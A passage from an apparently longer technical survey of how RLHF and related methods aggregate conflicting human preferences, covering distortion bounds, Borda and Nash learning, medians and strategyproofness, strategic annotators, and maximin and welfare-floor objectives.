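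In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure the loss in average utility with a ratio they call distortion. They divide the highest achievable average utility by the average utility a method achieves, and take the worst case over all possible populations of users. A distortion of 2 means the method always achieves at least half the highest achievable average utility.

Utilities run from 0 to 1 in this analysis, so a user's utilities for two options can differ by at most 1. The Bradley–Terry formula multiplies this difference by a parameter k, and users more reliably choose the option they prefer when k is higher.

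The joke example fits this scale with k at 10. The 70% get a utility of 0.1 from jokes and 0 from plain answers, while the 30% get 0 from jokes and 1 from plain answers. The average utility is 0.07 with jokes and 0.3 with plain answers, so a method that chooses jokes falls short of the best choice by a factor of 4.3.

Some loss is unavoidable when each user supplies one comparison. Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

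(k/2) × (1 + exp(−k)) / (1 − exp(−k))

Suppose k is 4.6, so that users choose a perfect response over a worthless one 99% of the time. About 2.3% of users value one response at 1 and all others at 0. Everyone else values that response at 0 and all the others at 0.01. Every response then wins half of its comparisons against every other, so the data don't show which response the 2.3% prefer. That response has an average utility of 0.023, which is 2.34 times the 0.0098 of each of the others. A method that uses only these comparisons has to guess, and with many candidates it will almost certainly miss the best response.

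With k at 4.6 in the formula, a very weak preference changes the win rate 2.34 times as much per point of utility as the strongest possible preference does. More comparisons from new users cannot correct this, because the data don't include the strength of each preference.

Pooled training has a worse guarantee than this minimum. Without a limit on how far the model can move from its starting point, RLHF trains it to always produce the response with the highest Borda score. Gölz and colleagues proved that the distortion of RLHF is at most the square of the minimum and, when k is large, at least about k. In *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, Alipour and Goyal (2026) later proved an upper bound of twice the minimum for the Borda count. The table uses the lower of these two upper bounds.

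| k | Chance of choosing a perfect response over a worthless one | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Proven upper bound for Borda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 4.6 | 99% | 2.34 | 4.69 |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 5.00 | 10.00 |

Distortion is worse when users choose more reliably. Users make more mistakes when two responses are close in value to them, so the frequency of mistakes indicates how strong their preference is. As choices become more reliable (larger k), slight and strong preferences start to produce the same choices.

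The new bound shows that the Borda count is a reasonable rule by this standard. Alipour and Goyal found that rules based only on people's favourite responses do much worse. For example, if a developer picks a random user and follows their first choice, the worst-case distortion grows in proportion to the number of candidates, whereas the Borda bound doesn't depend on that number.

### Nash learning and maximal lotteries

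Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced, achieves the lowest possible distortion. The developer trains a policy that no other policy can beat in more than half of comparisons, usually by having it compete against versions of itself. The method doesn't need a reward score for each response.

For a single prompt with no limit on drift, the result is a maximal lottery, a voting rule that assigns each response a probability. In the wedding example, the funny toast beats the sentimental toast by seven votes to three and each poem by six to four, so the lottery always selects it, whether there is one poem or two. Adding exact copies of a response never affects a maximal lottery, but Halpern and colleagues note that adding near-copies sometimes can.

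Majority preferences can also form a cycle. If a third of users rank the toasts funny, sentimental, poem; another third rank them sentimental, poem, funny; and the rest rank them poem, funny, sentimental, then each toast loses to another by two to one. The maximal lottery then gives each toast a one-in-three chance.

The policy with the highest average utility wins at most half of its comparisons against the Nash policy. It can have a much higher average utility than the Nash policy only if its advantages come from strong preferences and its disadvantages from weak ones. When k is 4.6, weak preferences affect the win rate at most 2.34 times as much per point of utility as strong ones. This gives the distortion bound: the best policy's average utility is at most 2.34 times the Nash policy's.

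However, Nash learning does not recover how strong anyone's preferences are. In the joke example, it would choose jokes, as pooled training and the sign estimator would, because jokes win 51% of comparisons. The resulting factor of 4.3 is close to the limit of 5 for k = 10.

### The effect of limiting drift

When training limits how far the model can drift from its starting point, Gölz and colleagues compare each method with the best policy allowed by the same limit. The guarantee for Nash learning stays the same, but RLHF's worst-case distortion grows at least exponentially with k.

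The proof uses three responses, A, B and C. Suppose k is 10 and almost everyone values C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0, while one user in 5,000 values only B, at 1. The average utility of A is then about 500 times that of B, but B beats C in 2.5 of every 10,000 comparisons and A beats C in only 2.2. If nearly all comparisons involve C, this small difference determines the rewards, and B scores higher than A. A starting model that almost never writes C cannot learn to produce it much within the drift limit, so training moves the model towards B instead of A.

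This requires C to appear in comparisons tens of thousands of times as often as A or B, although the model almost never produces it. A developer who draws comparisons from the starting model avoids that mismatch. Gölz and colleagues do not know how high RLHF's distortion can go in that case, only that it can still reach about k. If the developer instead chooses the two responses in each pair jointly, so that some responses are compared mostly with particular others, RLHF's distortion can be unlimited, while Nash learning keeps its guarantee.

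The same results apply to leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, where users vote between answers from two anonymous AI models and a Bradley–Terry model fitted to the votes ranks the AI models. Chatbot Arena shows new and highly ranked models more often. Gölz and colleagues warn that its ranking may therefore depend heavily on which models it pairs, and that the top model could be much less useful to the average user than another model.

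### Worst cases and ordinary data

Distortion bounds describe the worst-case population, so a developer cannot use them to predict how much utility a method loses on ordinary data, or which of two methods will do better there. In the wedding example with two poems, Nash learning chooses the funny toast and pooled training chooses the sentimental one. Suppose the six users who like the funny toast best value it at 1 and the sentimental one at 0.9, while the other four value their first choice at 1, their second at 0.5 and their third at 0. The average utility is then 0.65 for the funny toast and 0.84 for the sentimental one, so pooled training does better despite its weaker guarantee.

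Measurements on real ratings are still rare. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used people's ratings of four coffees, simulated one comparison per person for training, and measured utility with held-out ratings. They compared the utility that each of several overlapping groups received with what the best single policy for that group would have given it. Under Nash learning, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.28, so it received about 78% of the utility it could have had. A policy that took group membership into account reduced the distortion to 1.08.

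These losses are far smaller than most of the worst-case figures above. Brodkey and colleagues also prove that the loss under such methods approaches zero when nearly everyone in a group shares a favourite response that the model can learn to give. But a test with four coffees is easier than open-ended conversation, and a minority of drinkers probably care less about their coffee than a low-income student cares about college funding.

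### When the reward model cannot fit everyone

The Borda theorem assumes that each response can have its own score. Real reward models calculate scores from shared features, so they can score a response that every user prefers below an alternative.

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) discusses an example from earlier work by Ge and colleagues, in which responses have two numerical features that we can call detail and warmth. One group of users values both equally, while a smaller group wants less detail and doesn't care about warmth. For some sets of responses, the best-fitting linear reward model puts all its weight on detail. Suppose one response is slightly less detailed than another but has a larger advantage in warmth. The first group prefers it because the extra warmth outweighs the missing detail, and the second group prefers it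 because it is less detailed, but the reward model gives it the lower score.

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the problem can persist with more flexible reward models, namely polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks whose parameters are limited in size. For linear reward models, they prove under certain assumptions that the model follows unanimous preferences if the compared responses differ equally often in every direction and always by the same amount. The model can still contradict majority preferences under those conditions. Real comparisons are much less evenly spread, so it is worth checking which kinds of difference the dataset covers, including those that few comparisons test.

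### Asking each person a second question

*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) studies a model in which each user's utility is a weighted sum of features and the developer can ask about any combination of feature differences. In this model, one comparison from each of many users is enough to find the response with the highest average utility.

This is consistent with the lower bound on distortion because Ge and colleagues assume that every user's weights have the same overall size, so no user can care ten times as much as another. In the joke example, their method would count a user who loses 10 the same as one who gains 1, so it would choose the jokes.

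Even with that assumption, one comparison per person doesn't show how unequally a response treats users. A population split into two equal and opposite camps divides 50:50 on every comparison, and so does a population whose tastes are spread evenly in all directions. A second comparison from each user distinguishes the two, because in the divided population a user's first answer predicts their answer to any other question, while in the evenly spread population it does little to predict their answer to an unrelated one. Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person are enough to recover the whole distribution of preferences, given enough people. One comparison per person also works if users report whether their preference is strong.

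Many developers already collect several comparisons from each annotator and could keep each person's comparisons linked with an anonymous identifier. They would also have to change how they combine the comparisons, because the lower bound on distortion applies to the Borda count and maximal lotteries no matter how many comparisons each user provides.

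## The median and majority vote

A developer who cannot measure how strongly people feel can use the median or a majority vote, since neither requires that information. In some settings, these methods also remove any reason for people to exaggerate their preferences.

The scientist Francis Galton made an early case for the median in *One Vote, One Value* (1907), a letter to the journal Nature about how a jury should set damages or a committee should decide the size of a grant. He thought each member should have equal authority, but if they average their figures, someone who names an absurd sum moves the result further than anyone else. In *Statistical Investigations*, a chapter of a biography of Galton, Karl Pearson quotes Galton's complaint that the average gives "voting power to 'cranks' in proportion to their crankiness". In a later letter, Galton wrote that every estimate except the median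 is "condemned in advance by a majority of the voters", because most members think any sum above the median is too high and any sum below it is too low.

In 1899 Galton described how to find the median by a show of hands, so the members don't have to name figures. The chair names two sums, say £100 and £200, and counts how many members want less than £100, how many want more than £200 and how many want something in between. If 20% want less than £100, 30% want more than £200 and the members' figures follow a normal distribution, the median is about £162.

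The median varies more from sample to sample than the mean does. According to Pearson's *Life and Letters of Francis Galton*, this discouraged statisticians from using the median on careful measurements. If users' ideal points are normally distributed, a developer would have to ask about 57% more users to estimate the median as precisely as the mean.

Galton's argument also fits juries better than it fits users. A jury is estimating something, so an extreme figure is probably a mistake. A user who wants very long answers isn't mistaken about anything, so a method that ignores how far away that user's ideal point lies may be ignoring a real preference.

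### Exaggerating an ideal point

The users in group A have ideal lengths of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, with a mean of 4 and a median of 3. If the developer uses the mean, the user at 3 can report 0 and lower the length from 4 to 3.4, which is 0.4 from this user's ideal instead of 1.

Other users can do the same. If everyone exaggerates as far as it helps them, the users at 1, 2 and 3 report 0 and the users at 4 and 10 report 10. The mean is 4 again, but only one of the five reports is true, and the developer's data now seem to show two extreme camps.

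No user can move the median closer to their own ideal by misreporting it. The user at 10 wants longer answers, but any report above 3 leaves the median at 3, and a report below 3 lowers it. The users at 1 and 2 want shorter answers, but they can only raise the median. Coordinating doesn't help either, because raising the median requires someone whose ideal is 3 or less to report more than 3, and that person ends up worse off.

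The economist Duncan Black connected the median to voting in 1948. His median voter theorem applies when preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each person likes options less the further they lie in either direction from that person's ideal. With an odd number of voters, the median ideal point then beats every other option in a majority vote. In group A, a length of 3 beats 4 because the users at 1, 2 and 3 prefer it, and it beats 2 because the users at 3, 4 and 10 do. The same holds for any alternative, because a majority of voters always have their ideal at the median or on the opposite side of it from the alternative.

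In 1980 another economist, Hervé Moulin, identified which other rules are strategyproof for single-peaked preferences. Suppose a rule uses only the reported ideal points, treats all users alike and never picks an outcome that everyone would agree to change. Moulin proved that such a rule is strategyproof only if it takes the median of the users' reports and a set of fixed reports. The developer chooses the fixed reports in advance, and there is one fewer of them than there are users. Their values determine which users the rule favours.

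| Four fixed reports | Result in group A | Result in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 10, 10 (the ordinary median) | 3 | 1 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 (the lowest ideal point) | 1 | 1 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2, 4, 6, 8 | 4 | 4 |

With fixed reports at 2, 4, 6 and 8, the results are close to the means of 4 and 4.2. They are also the lengths that would result if the developer used the mean and everyone exaggerated. A developer can therefore get something like the mean on a single scale without giving anyone a reason to lie. But a length of 4 in group B still doesn't suit the users who want 1 or those who want 9.

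### Majority vote as a median

A majority vote between two responses, X and Y, also depends on a median. If users always choose the response they prefer, each user votes for X exactly when their utility for X minus their utility for Y is positive. With an odd number of users and no ties, more than half of these differences are positive exactly when the median, or middle value, is positive, so the sign of the median determines which response wins.

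In the earlier example, users 1 and 2 prefer X by 1 point each and user 3 prefers Y by 9, so the differences are 1, 1 and −9. Their median is 1, so X wins the vote, while their mean is −2.33, so averaging favours Y. Changing −9 to −900 would not affect the vote. This protects users 1 and 2 if user 3 is exaggerating, or if the difference is large only because user 3 chooses very consistently. But if user 3 really has that much at stake, the vote gives users 1 and 2 small gains and user 3 a large loss.

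The median and majority vote can differ when people choose inconsistently. Under the Bradley–Terry model, users 1 and 2 each pick X 73% of the time and user 3 almost never does. If each of them votes once, X gets a majority only 53% of the time, even though two of the three prefer it.

Medians also explain the majority cycle among the three wedding toasts. The table has three users, one for each of the rankings that produced the cycle. Each user values their favourite toast at 2, their second choice at 1 and their last choice at 0.

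| | Funny minus sentimental | Sentimental minus poem | Poem minus funny |
|---|---|---|---|
| User 1: funny, sentimental, poem | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| User 2: sentimental, poem, funny | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| User 3: poem, funny, sentimental | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| Mean | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Median | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each user's three differences add up to zero, so the three means do too, and a ranking by means can never form a cycle. The medians don't have to add up to zero because a different pair of users makes up the majority in each column.

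Majority votes can't produce cycles when the options lie on a single scale and everyone's preferences are single-peaked. Given any three lengths, for example, nobody ranks the middle one last. The three toasts can't be placed along a line that makes everyone's preferences single-peaked, because each toast is somebody's last choice.

### Majority labels before training

Some developers ask several annotators to compare each pair of responses and keep only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues point out that many prominent alignment projects do this before fitting the reward model, treating the minority's votes as noise.

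Majority labels change the voting rule from the Borda count to the Copeland rule, because they replace every win rate between two responses with 1 or 0. A response's average win rate then becomes the share of opponents it beats by majority, and the reward model ranks responses by that share.

In the wedding example with ten users, the funny toast wins every majority contest, so adding the second poem, which changed the Borda winner, does not change the majority winner. Near-duplicates can still matter when there is a cycle. In the table above, for example, each toast wins one contest. If the developer adds a second poem that ties with the first, the sentimental toast beats both poems and leads with two wins.

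Majority labels also don't record how close a vote was. In the earlier example, jokes won 51% of comparisons and received barely more reward than plain answers. If every label favours jokes, the reward gap depends on when the developer stops training or how heavily they penalise large scores. With a gap of 5 and β at 1, a model that initially included jokes half the time would include them 99% of the time.

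However, producing such labels from a 51% majority would take an enormous panel. Three randomly chosen annotators would produce a majority for jokes 52% of the time, and the developer would need about 10,000 annotators per pair to raise that to 99%. A panel of one is the same as ordinary pooled training, so small panels give a result between the Borda count and the Copeland rule. They differ most from pooled training on pairs where people already lean clearly one way.

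### An experiment on toxic answers

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares majority voting with four other ways to handle disagreement. In the study, 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rated answers that a model without safety filtering gave to gender-related prompts. They used five-point scales, including one for toxicity. About three people rated each of the 1,761 prompt–answer pairs, and their ratings differed in about 85% of cases.

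The researchers prepared the toxicity ratings in five ways and fine-tuned seven language models on each version. GPT-4o-mini then scored the toxicity of the fine-tuned models' answers. Its scores agreed with those of human experts 85% of the time.

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating for each pair | −0.229 |
| Majority rating for each pair | −0.158 |
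| One rater's rating for each pair | −0.146 |
| Only pairs with unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Majority voting reduced toxicity about two-thirds as much as keeping every rating did, and hardly more than relying on a single rater. How the ratings were combined mattered more than the raters' gender. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's, while the gap between keeping every rating and majority voting was 0.084.

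Part of the difference could come from the amount of training data. Keeping every rating gives 5,475 ratings, one label per pair gives at most 1,761, and only about 260 pairs had unanimous ratings. But averaging also leaves one label per pair, and it did nearly as well as keeping every rating. Majority voting may have done worse because three raters with five options often have no majority. For example, ratings of 1, 3 and 5 have no majority, but their average and median are both 3. Ali and colleagues didn't include the median, which would have been a natural alternative.

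The experiment also measured toxicity, not how much people liked the answers. If most users find an answer harmless and a few find it toxic, a model that avoids such answers will score well on toxicity but may still disappoint the majority. The experiment is therefore good evidence that majority labels discard useful information about harm, but it does not establish which method gives users the highest average utility.

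### Medians of several features

Answers differ in more than length, and there is no obvious way to rank users on several features at once. The simplest way to extend the median to several features is the coordinatewise median, which takes the median of users' weights separately for each feature.

Suppose one user cares only about whether answers cite sources, another only about plain wording and a third only about warmth. Their reward parameters are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Two of the three weights on each feature are 0, so the coordinatewise median is (0, 0, 0). Training on it would reward every response equally, although all three users would be happy with a warm, plainly worded answer that cites its sources. The mean gives each feature a weight of one-third, so training on it would favour that answer.

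The result is worse if each user slightly dislikes the other two features instead of being indifferent to them, so that the parameters are (1, −0.1, −0.1), (−0.1, 1, −0.1) and (−0.1, −0.1, 1). The coordinatewise median is then −0.1 on every feature, so the model follows the majority on each one and learns to avoid all three. If each feature is either present or absent, every user gets 0 from the resulting answers but would have got 0.8 from an answer with all three features.

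The coordinatewise median also depends on how the developer defines the features. Suppose three users' weights on detail and warmth are (2, 0), (0, 2) and (−1, −1). The median is (0, 0), so neither feature counts. If the developer instead describes the same responses by the sum of detail and warmth and the difference between them, the same preferences give weights of (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 0). The median is then (1, 0), and the model learns to give more of both detail and warmth. The mean favours more of both under either description.

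In a reward model built on a neural network, the features are usually internal quantities not chosen for their meaning. Rotating them and adjusting the weights to match leaves every user's scores the same but can change the median. A developer could instead use the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the users' weights, which doesn't depend on rotation but isn't strategyproof. For the users who care about sources, wording and warmth, it gives each of those features a weight of one-third.

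### How much one dishonest annotator can change

Averaging avoids these problems, but annotators can manipulate it. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025), each annotator has private weights on a set of features and may answer comparisons as if they had different weights. The developer sees only the answers.

Suppose one annotator cares only about detail and another only about warmth. Response A has half a unit of each, and response B has three-quarters of a unit of detail and no warmth. If both annotators report honestly, A's total utility is 1 and B's is 0.75, so a developer who maximises the total chooses A. If the annotator who cares about detail pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like detail, A's apparent total falls to 0.5, the developer chooses B, and that annotator gets a utility of 0.75 instead of 0.5. Kleine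 Buening and colleagues show that similar lies work against a method that maximises the utility of the worst-off annotator.

Everyone else can lose almost all their utility. Suppose ten annotators value response A at 1 and response B at 0, while an eleventh values A at 0 and B at 0.01. Response B also has many bullet points, which nobody cares about. If the eleventh annotator always chooses as if bullet points mattered more than everything else, the developer may estimate that B is worth more than 10 to that person. The developer then trains the model towards B, which gains the dishonest annotator 0.01 but reduces total utility from 10 to 0.01.

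The proof of this result limits the size of anyone's weights, but the honest annotators' weights are so far below the limit that one person at the limit can outweigh them all. Rescaling everyone's weights to the same overall size would stop the lie about bullet points from working, because one annotator could no longer outweigh ten. Smaller lies could still change a close decision, as in the example with detail and warmth.

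### The cost of making lies useless

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s, limits a developer's choice of strategyproof methods. If people may rank the options in any order, at least three options can win, and the rule involves no chance, then the only strategyproof rule is to let one fixed person decide. The theorem doesn't apply to medians on a single scale, because single-peaked preferences rule out some rankings. For example, nobody with such preferences about answer length ranks both a very short and a very long answer above a medium one.

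Kleine Buening and colleagues use the theorem to work out how much utility a strategyproof method can lose. Five annotators might each have a different favourite response, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to the others, but share a second choice worth 0.99 to each. The shared second choice has a total utility of 4.95, but any one annotator who decides alone will pick their own favourite, for a total of about 1, roughly a fifth of what the group could have had. With k annotators, the fraction can fall to 1/k.

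Adding chance doesn't improve the guarantee. According to a later theorem by Gibbard, every strategyproof rule that uses chance is a mixture of rules that let one person decide and rules that only choose between two fixed responses. A person who decides alone never picks the shared second choice. If the list of candidates is long, the two-response rules almost never pick at least one of them, and that one could be the shared second choice. Therefore, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best total utility. A developer can guarantee that much by following a randomly drawn annotator, provided no utilities are negative.

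This worst case is plausible. It involves a response that is nobody's favourite but that everyone likes almost as much as their own favourite, which is the sort of compromise a developer would hope to find. A developer can guarantee a better result only by restricting which preferences people can have or which responses the model can give.

### The pessimistic median

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method of their own, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, where an MLE (maximum likelihood estimate) is the set of weights that best fits an annotator's comparisons. It has four steps:

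1. The developer fits a Bradley–Terry model to each annotator's comparisons separately.
2. Around each annotator's estimated weights, the developer draws a region that very probably contains the true ones. The region shrinks as the annotator makes more comparisons.
3. The developer considers every coordinatewise median that could result from picking one set of weights from each annotator's region.
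4. For each policy, the developer finds the lowest expected reward under any of these medians, then chooses the policy for which this lowest value is highest.

The last step makes the method pessimistic. It steers the model away from responses that look good only because few comparisons have tested them.

The guarantees rest on the strong assumption that the model can set the average amount of each feature independently of the others, so that the available combinations form a box. The best policy then provides as much as possible of every feature with a positive median weight and as little as possible of every feature with a negative one. If the developer knows the reported weights exactly, the method amounts to a separate majority vote on whether there should be more or less of each feature.

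Lying doesn't help in that case. An annotator who wants more warmth gains nothing by exaggerating. If the median weight on warmth is positive, the model already gives as much warmth as it can. If the median is negative, it stays negative, because the annotator's honest report is already positive and a larger number doesn't move the median. Pretending to want less warmth could only make the model less warm.

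Without the box, an annotator can gain by lying. Suppose three annotators have weights of (10, 4), (5, 10) and (5, 0) on detail and warmth, and the model can give only two responses. Response A has 2 units of each feature, and response B has 3 units of detail and no warmth. The coordinatewise median is (5, 4), which gives A 18 points and B 15, so the developer chooses A. The annotator with weights (10, 4) prefers B, by 30 to 28. By claiming not to care about warmth, this annotator changes the median to (5, 0), and B wins by 15 to 10. The annotator with weights (5, 0) also prefers B, so when everyone was honest, the developer chose the response that most of the group liked less.

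If a model could give 3 units of detail and 2 of warmth at once, these annotators would have nothing to disagree about. But an answer of limited length can't always provide both full detail and plenty of reassurance. The assumption also excludes ideal points in the middle of a scale, because describing them requires both length and its square as features, and a model can't set the two independently. The method's guarantees therefore don't cover groups A and B.

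### What the guarantees require

When the developer has to estimate people's weights, an annotator may still gain by lying, because estimation errors can turn a slightly positive median negative. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the gain is at most a constant multiple of

κ × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

Here d is the number of features, k the number of annotators, n the number of comparisons per annotator and δ the permitted chance that the guarantee fails. The coverage number κ is large if an annotator's comparisons leave some features almost untested. Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the bound if κ stays the same.

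A further guarantee limits how far the resulting average utility can fall below the best possible. The shortfall has two parts, apart from constants and another measure of coverage:

√(d × log(k/δ) / k) + k × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

The right-hand part covers estimation errors, and it is very large for realistic datasets. With ten features and 100 annotators who each make 67 comparisons, as the median annotator in the Community Alignment dataset did, k × √(d/n) alone is about 39, which is too large to be useful if utilities are around 1. The method's actual error is probably smaller, because the proof adds up every annotator's error. If each annotator's estimated weight is within 0.1 of the truth, the median of the estimates is within 0.1 of the true median, however many annotators there are.

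The left-hand part covers the gap between the median and the mean, and it shrinks as the number of annotators grows. The paper's claim that the method converges to the policy with the highest average utility depends on this. In a preprint of the paper, the derivation assumes that annotators' weights are independent draws from a distribution in which extreme values are rare. This assumption is too weak, because the median of a growing sample approaches the population's median, which can still differ from the population's mean.

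In the jokes example, the weights on jokes are 1 for 70% of annotators and −10 for the rest. None is more extreme than −10, so they satisfy the assumption. As the number of annotators grows, the median approaches 1 and the mean approaches −2.3. The method then includes jokes as often as it can, and more data makes this more certain. The proof fails because it treats weights above the mean as a small minority, but here they are 70% of the population.

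The convergence claim needs an extra condition, such as the symmetry that *The Sign Estimator* also relies on. Under the box assumption, a somewhat weaker condition is enough because only the signs matter. The median and the mean must agree on whether each feature is good or bad. Even that condition fails for the users who each liked one feature and slightly disliked the other two.

### Annotators who want to be the median

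A median discourages lying only if annotators care what the result is. *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Hao and Duan, 2024) studies annotators who want influence for its own sake. For each pair of responses, every annotator states the probability that one is better than the other, and the developer uses the median. Annotators benefit when the developer picks their number.

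Suppose three annotators believe 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. The developer uses the median, 0.5, so the annotator at 0.2 has no influence. That annotator can set the median by reporting 0.6. This moves the result further from the annotator's belief, which would be a loss for anyone who cared about the outcome, but here it counts as a success. Hao and Duan show that in equilibrium all annotators report the same number, which can be any number, even one that nobody believes.

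They propose weighting annotators by accuracy instead. After each round, the developer learns which response in each pair turned out to be better and reduces each annotator's weight in proportion to the squared error of their report. An annotator who thinks a response has a 70% chance of being better expects a squared error of 0.21 if they report 70% and 0.30 if they report 100%, so they expect to keep the most weight by reporting what they believe. In simulations with randomly generated preferences, the method's average error approached that of the most accurate annotator, while the errors of the mean and the median did not.

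The method needs a correct answer for every pair, which Hao and Duan take from customers' experience with the model. But when customers disagree, there is no single correct answer. If 60% of them prefer one response, an annotator who always says 60% has an expected squared error of 0.24. One who firmly states a personal preference for the less popular response has an expected squared error of 0.6 and soon loses most of their weight. The developer therefore rewards annotators for predicting what customers usually want, which helps find the majority's choice but leaves the minority with even less influence.

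Annotators' incentives probably depend on how the developer collects its data. People who rate answers from an assistant they use every day have a stake in how it behaves. Paid annotators may never use the model. If their pay depends on agreeing with colleagues, they have a reason to give the answer they expect most others to give, whether the developer uses a mean, a median or a vote.

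## Welfare floors, mixed outputs and small sets of models

Neither the mean nor the median protects users with unusual preferences. In group B, three users want a length of 1 and two want 9, so the median leaves those two 8 steps from their ideal. A developer who worries most about such users can choose the output that minimises the largest distance from any user's ideal. On a single scale, this is always the midpoint between the lowest and highest ideal points.

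| Length chosen in group B | Worst-off user's distance | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (median) | 8 | 3.2 |
| 4.2 (mean) | 4.8 | 3.84 |
| 5 (midpoint) | 4 | 4 |

The general rule, maximin, is to maximise the utility of the worst-off user. Here it gives the midpoint between the two most extreme preferences, regardless of the others. In group A that is a length of 5.5, although four of the five users want 4 or less. The user who wants 4 could claim to want 0, which would move the midpoint to 5, closer to their real preference.

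If users accept only lengths within 2 of their ideal, a length of 5 satisfies nobody in group B, and no other single length satisfies both camps. Flipping a coin between 1 and 9 satisfies every user half the time, so a developer following maximin would mix the two.

### Training for the worst-off group

Maximin can take a lot from one user to give a little to others. In the earlier example, users 1 and 2 value response X at 6 and response Y at 5, while user 3 values X at 0 and Y at 9. If the model always gives Y, users 1 and 2 are the worst off, with 5 each. Under maximin, the model would give X 40% of the time, so everyone gets 5.4 on average. Users 1 and 2 gain 0.4 each and user 3 loses 3.6.

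*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) applies this rule to groups of annotators. The developer doesn't have to know the groups in advance, because an expectation–maximisation algorithm alternates between estimating which group each annotator's choices fit and refitting a reward model for each group. The developer then trains the policy to maximise the lowest average reward of any group, with the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model.

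Their main example uses film reviews. A majority wants positive text and doesn't care about length, while a minority wants concise text and doesn't care about tone. A model trained on the pooled comparisons produced very positive text but did not make it concise. A review can be both short and positive, so the groups' preferences don't really conflict, and the average of their separate rewards would also favour such reviews. The example therefore supports estimating the groups' rewards separately more than it supports maximin.

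Chakraborty and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how much worse pooled training serves a group than a model trained for that group alone, and this bound rises with how distinctive the group's preferences are and with the share of annotators outside it. They call this an impossibility result, but any shared model, including a maximin model, will fall short for some group if the groups' best policies differ. According to *MPO* (2025), balancing competing objectives also makes training unstable, and training several reward models takes a lot of compute.

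A developer must also decide whether to protect groups on every response or on average over many prompts. Suppose one prompt has a response worth 10 to group A and 2 to group B, another has a response worth 2 to A and 10 to B, and both prompts also have a compromise response worth 3 to each group. Choosing the response that is best for the worse-off group on each prompt selects the compromise both times and gives each group an average of 3, while choosing the other two responses would give each group an average of 6.

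In *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) compared several ways of combining rewards, including taking the lowest group's reward for each response. In federated training, each group scores the model's outputs and sends only the scores to a central server, so its data stay private. The groups were countries in the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys. The researchers trained a small version of Google's Gemma model to rank four answers to a survey question by how popular they would be. Each country's score, from 0 to 1, depended on how many positions in the ranking were right for that country, with higher positions counting more.

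| Rule for combining rewards | Average score | Worst-served country's score | Evenness (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| Minimum | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.91 |
| Maximum | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.92 |
| Adaptive weights | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.95 |

The adaptive rule gives more weight to countries that the model has served badly so far, and reverts to a plain average when the scores are nearly equal. It had the best average and the most even scores, but the plain average did best for the worst-served country and the minimum rule did worst. Srewa and colleagues conclude that adaptive weights protect the worst-served group best. However, the worst-group scores they quote in support, such as 0.61, are listed in their results table as average scores.

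The gaps between the worst-served countries' scores are small enough to be due to chance. The researchers also trained the model to predict what share of a country chose each answer, with a reward based on the distance between the predicted and actual shares. The worst-served country's error was 0.06 or 0.07 under all four rules, though the researchers acknowledge that these surveys may be an easy case. The comparison gives no reason to expect that training on the minimum will raise the minimum, at least when the developer applies the minimum rule to each response separately.

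### Average utility with a floor

A welfare floor is a less drastic form of protection. The developer maximises average utility, but considers only policies that give every user at least a set amount. With X and Y, a floor of 5 changes nothing, because Y already gives everyone at least 5, and the average stays at 6.33. A floor of 5.2 requires the model to output X 20% of the time, which lowers the average to 5.87. The highest floor that any policy can meet is 5.4, which gives the maximin result and an average of 5.4.

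Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that maximising the average subject to a floor is equivalent to maximising a weighted average that gives extra weight to users who would otherwise fall below the floor. At a floor of 5.2, users 1 and 2 each count 4.5 times as much as user 3. X and Y then tie on the weighted average, and the floor determines how often the model gives each. They also prove that each successive equal increase in the floor reduces average utility by at least as much as the one before.

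Some floors don't require comparing one person's utility with another's. Wojtowicz and colleagues measure each user's utility relative to a model that chooses between two responses at random. A floor of zero then means that no user does worse than they would with random choice. Multiplying a user's utilities by ten doesn't change whether that user meets the floor. The same is true if the developer lets each user fall below the random-choice level by up to 5% of the most that user could gain over it. However, the average that the developer maximises still depends on a common scale.

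A floor of zero for every individual may be too strict. If two users want opposite things on every prompt, a model can keep both at or above zero only by leaving both at exactly zero. A larger group can have the same effect even if no two users are exact opposites. With 15 features, 16 users are enough to rule out every model that does better than coin flips for anyone.

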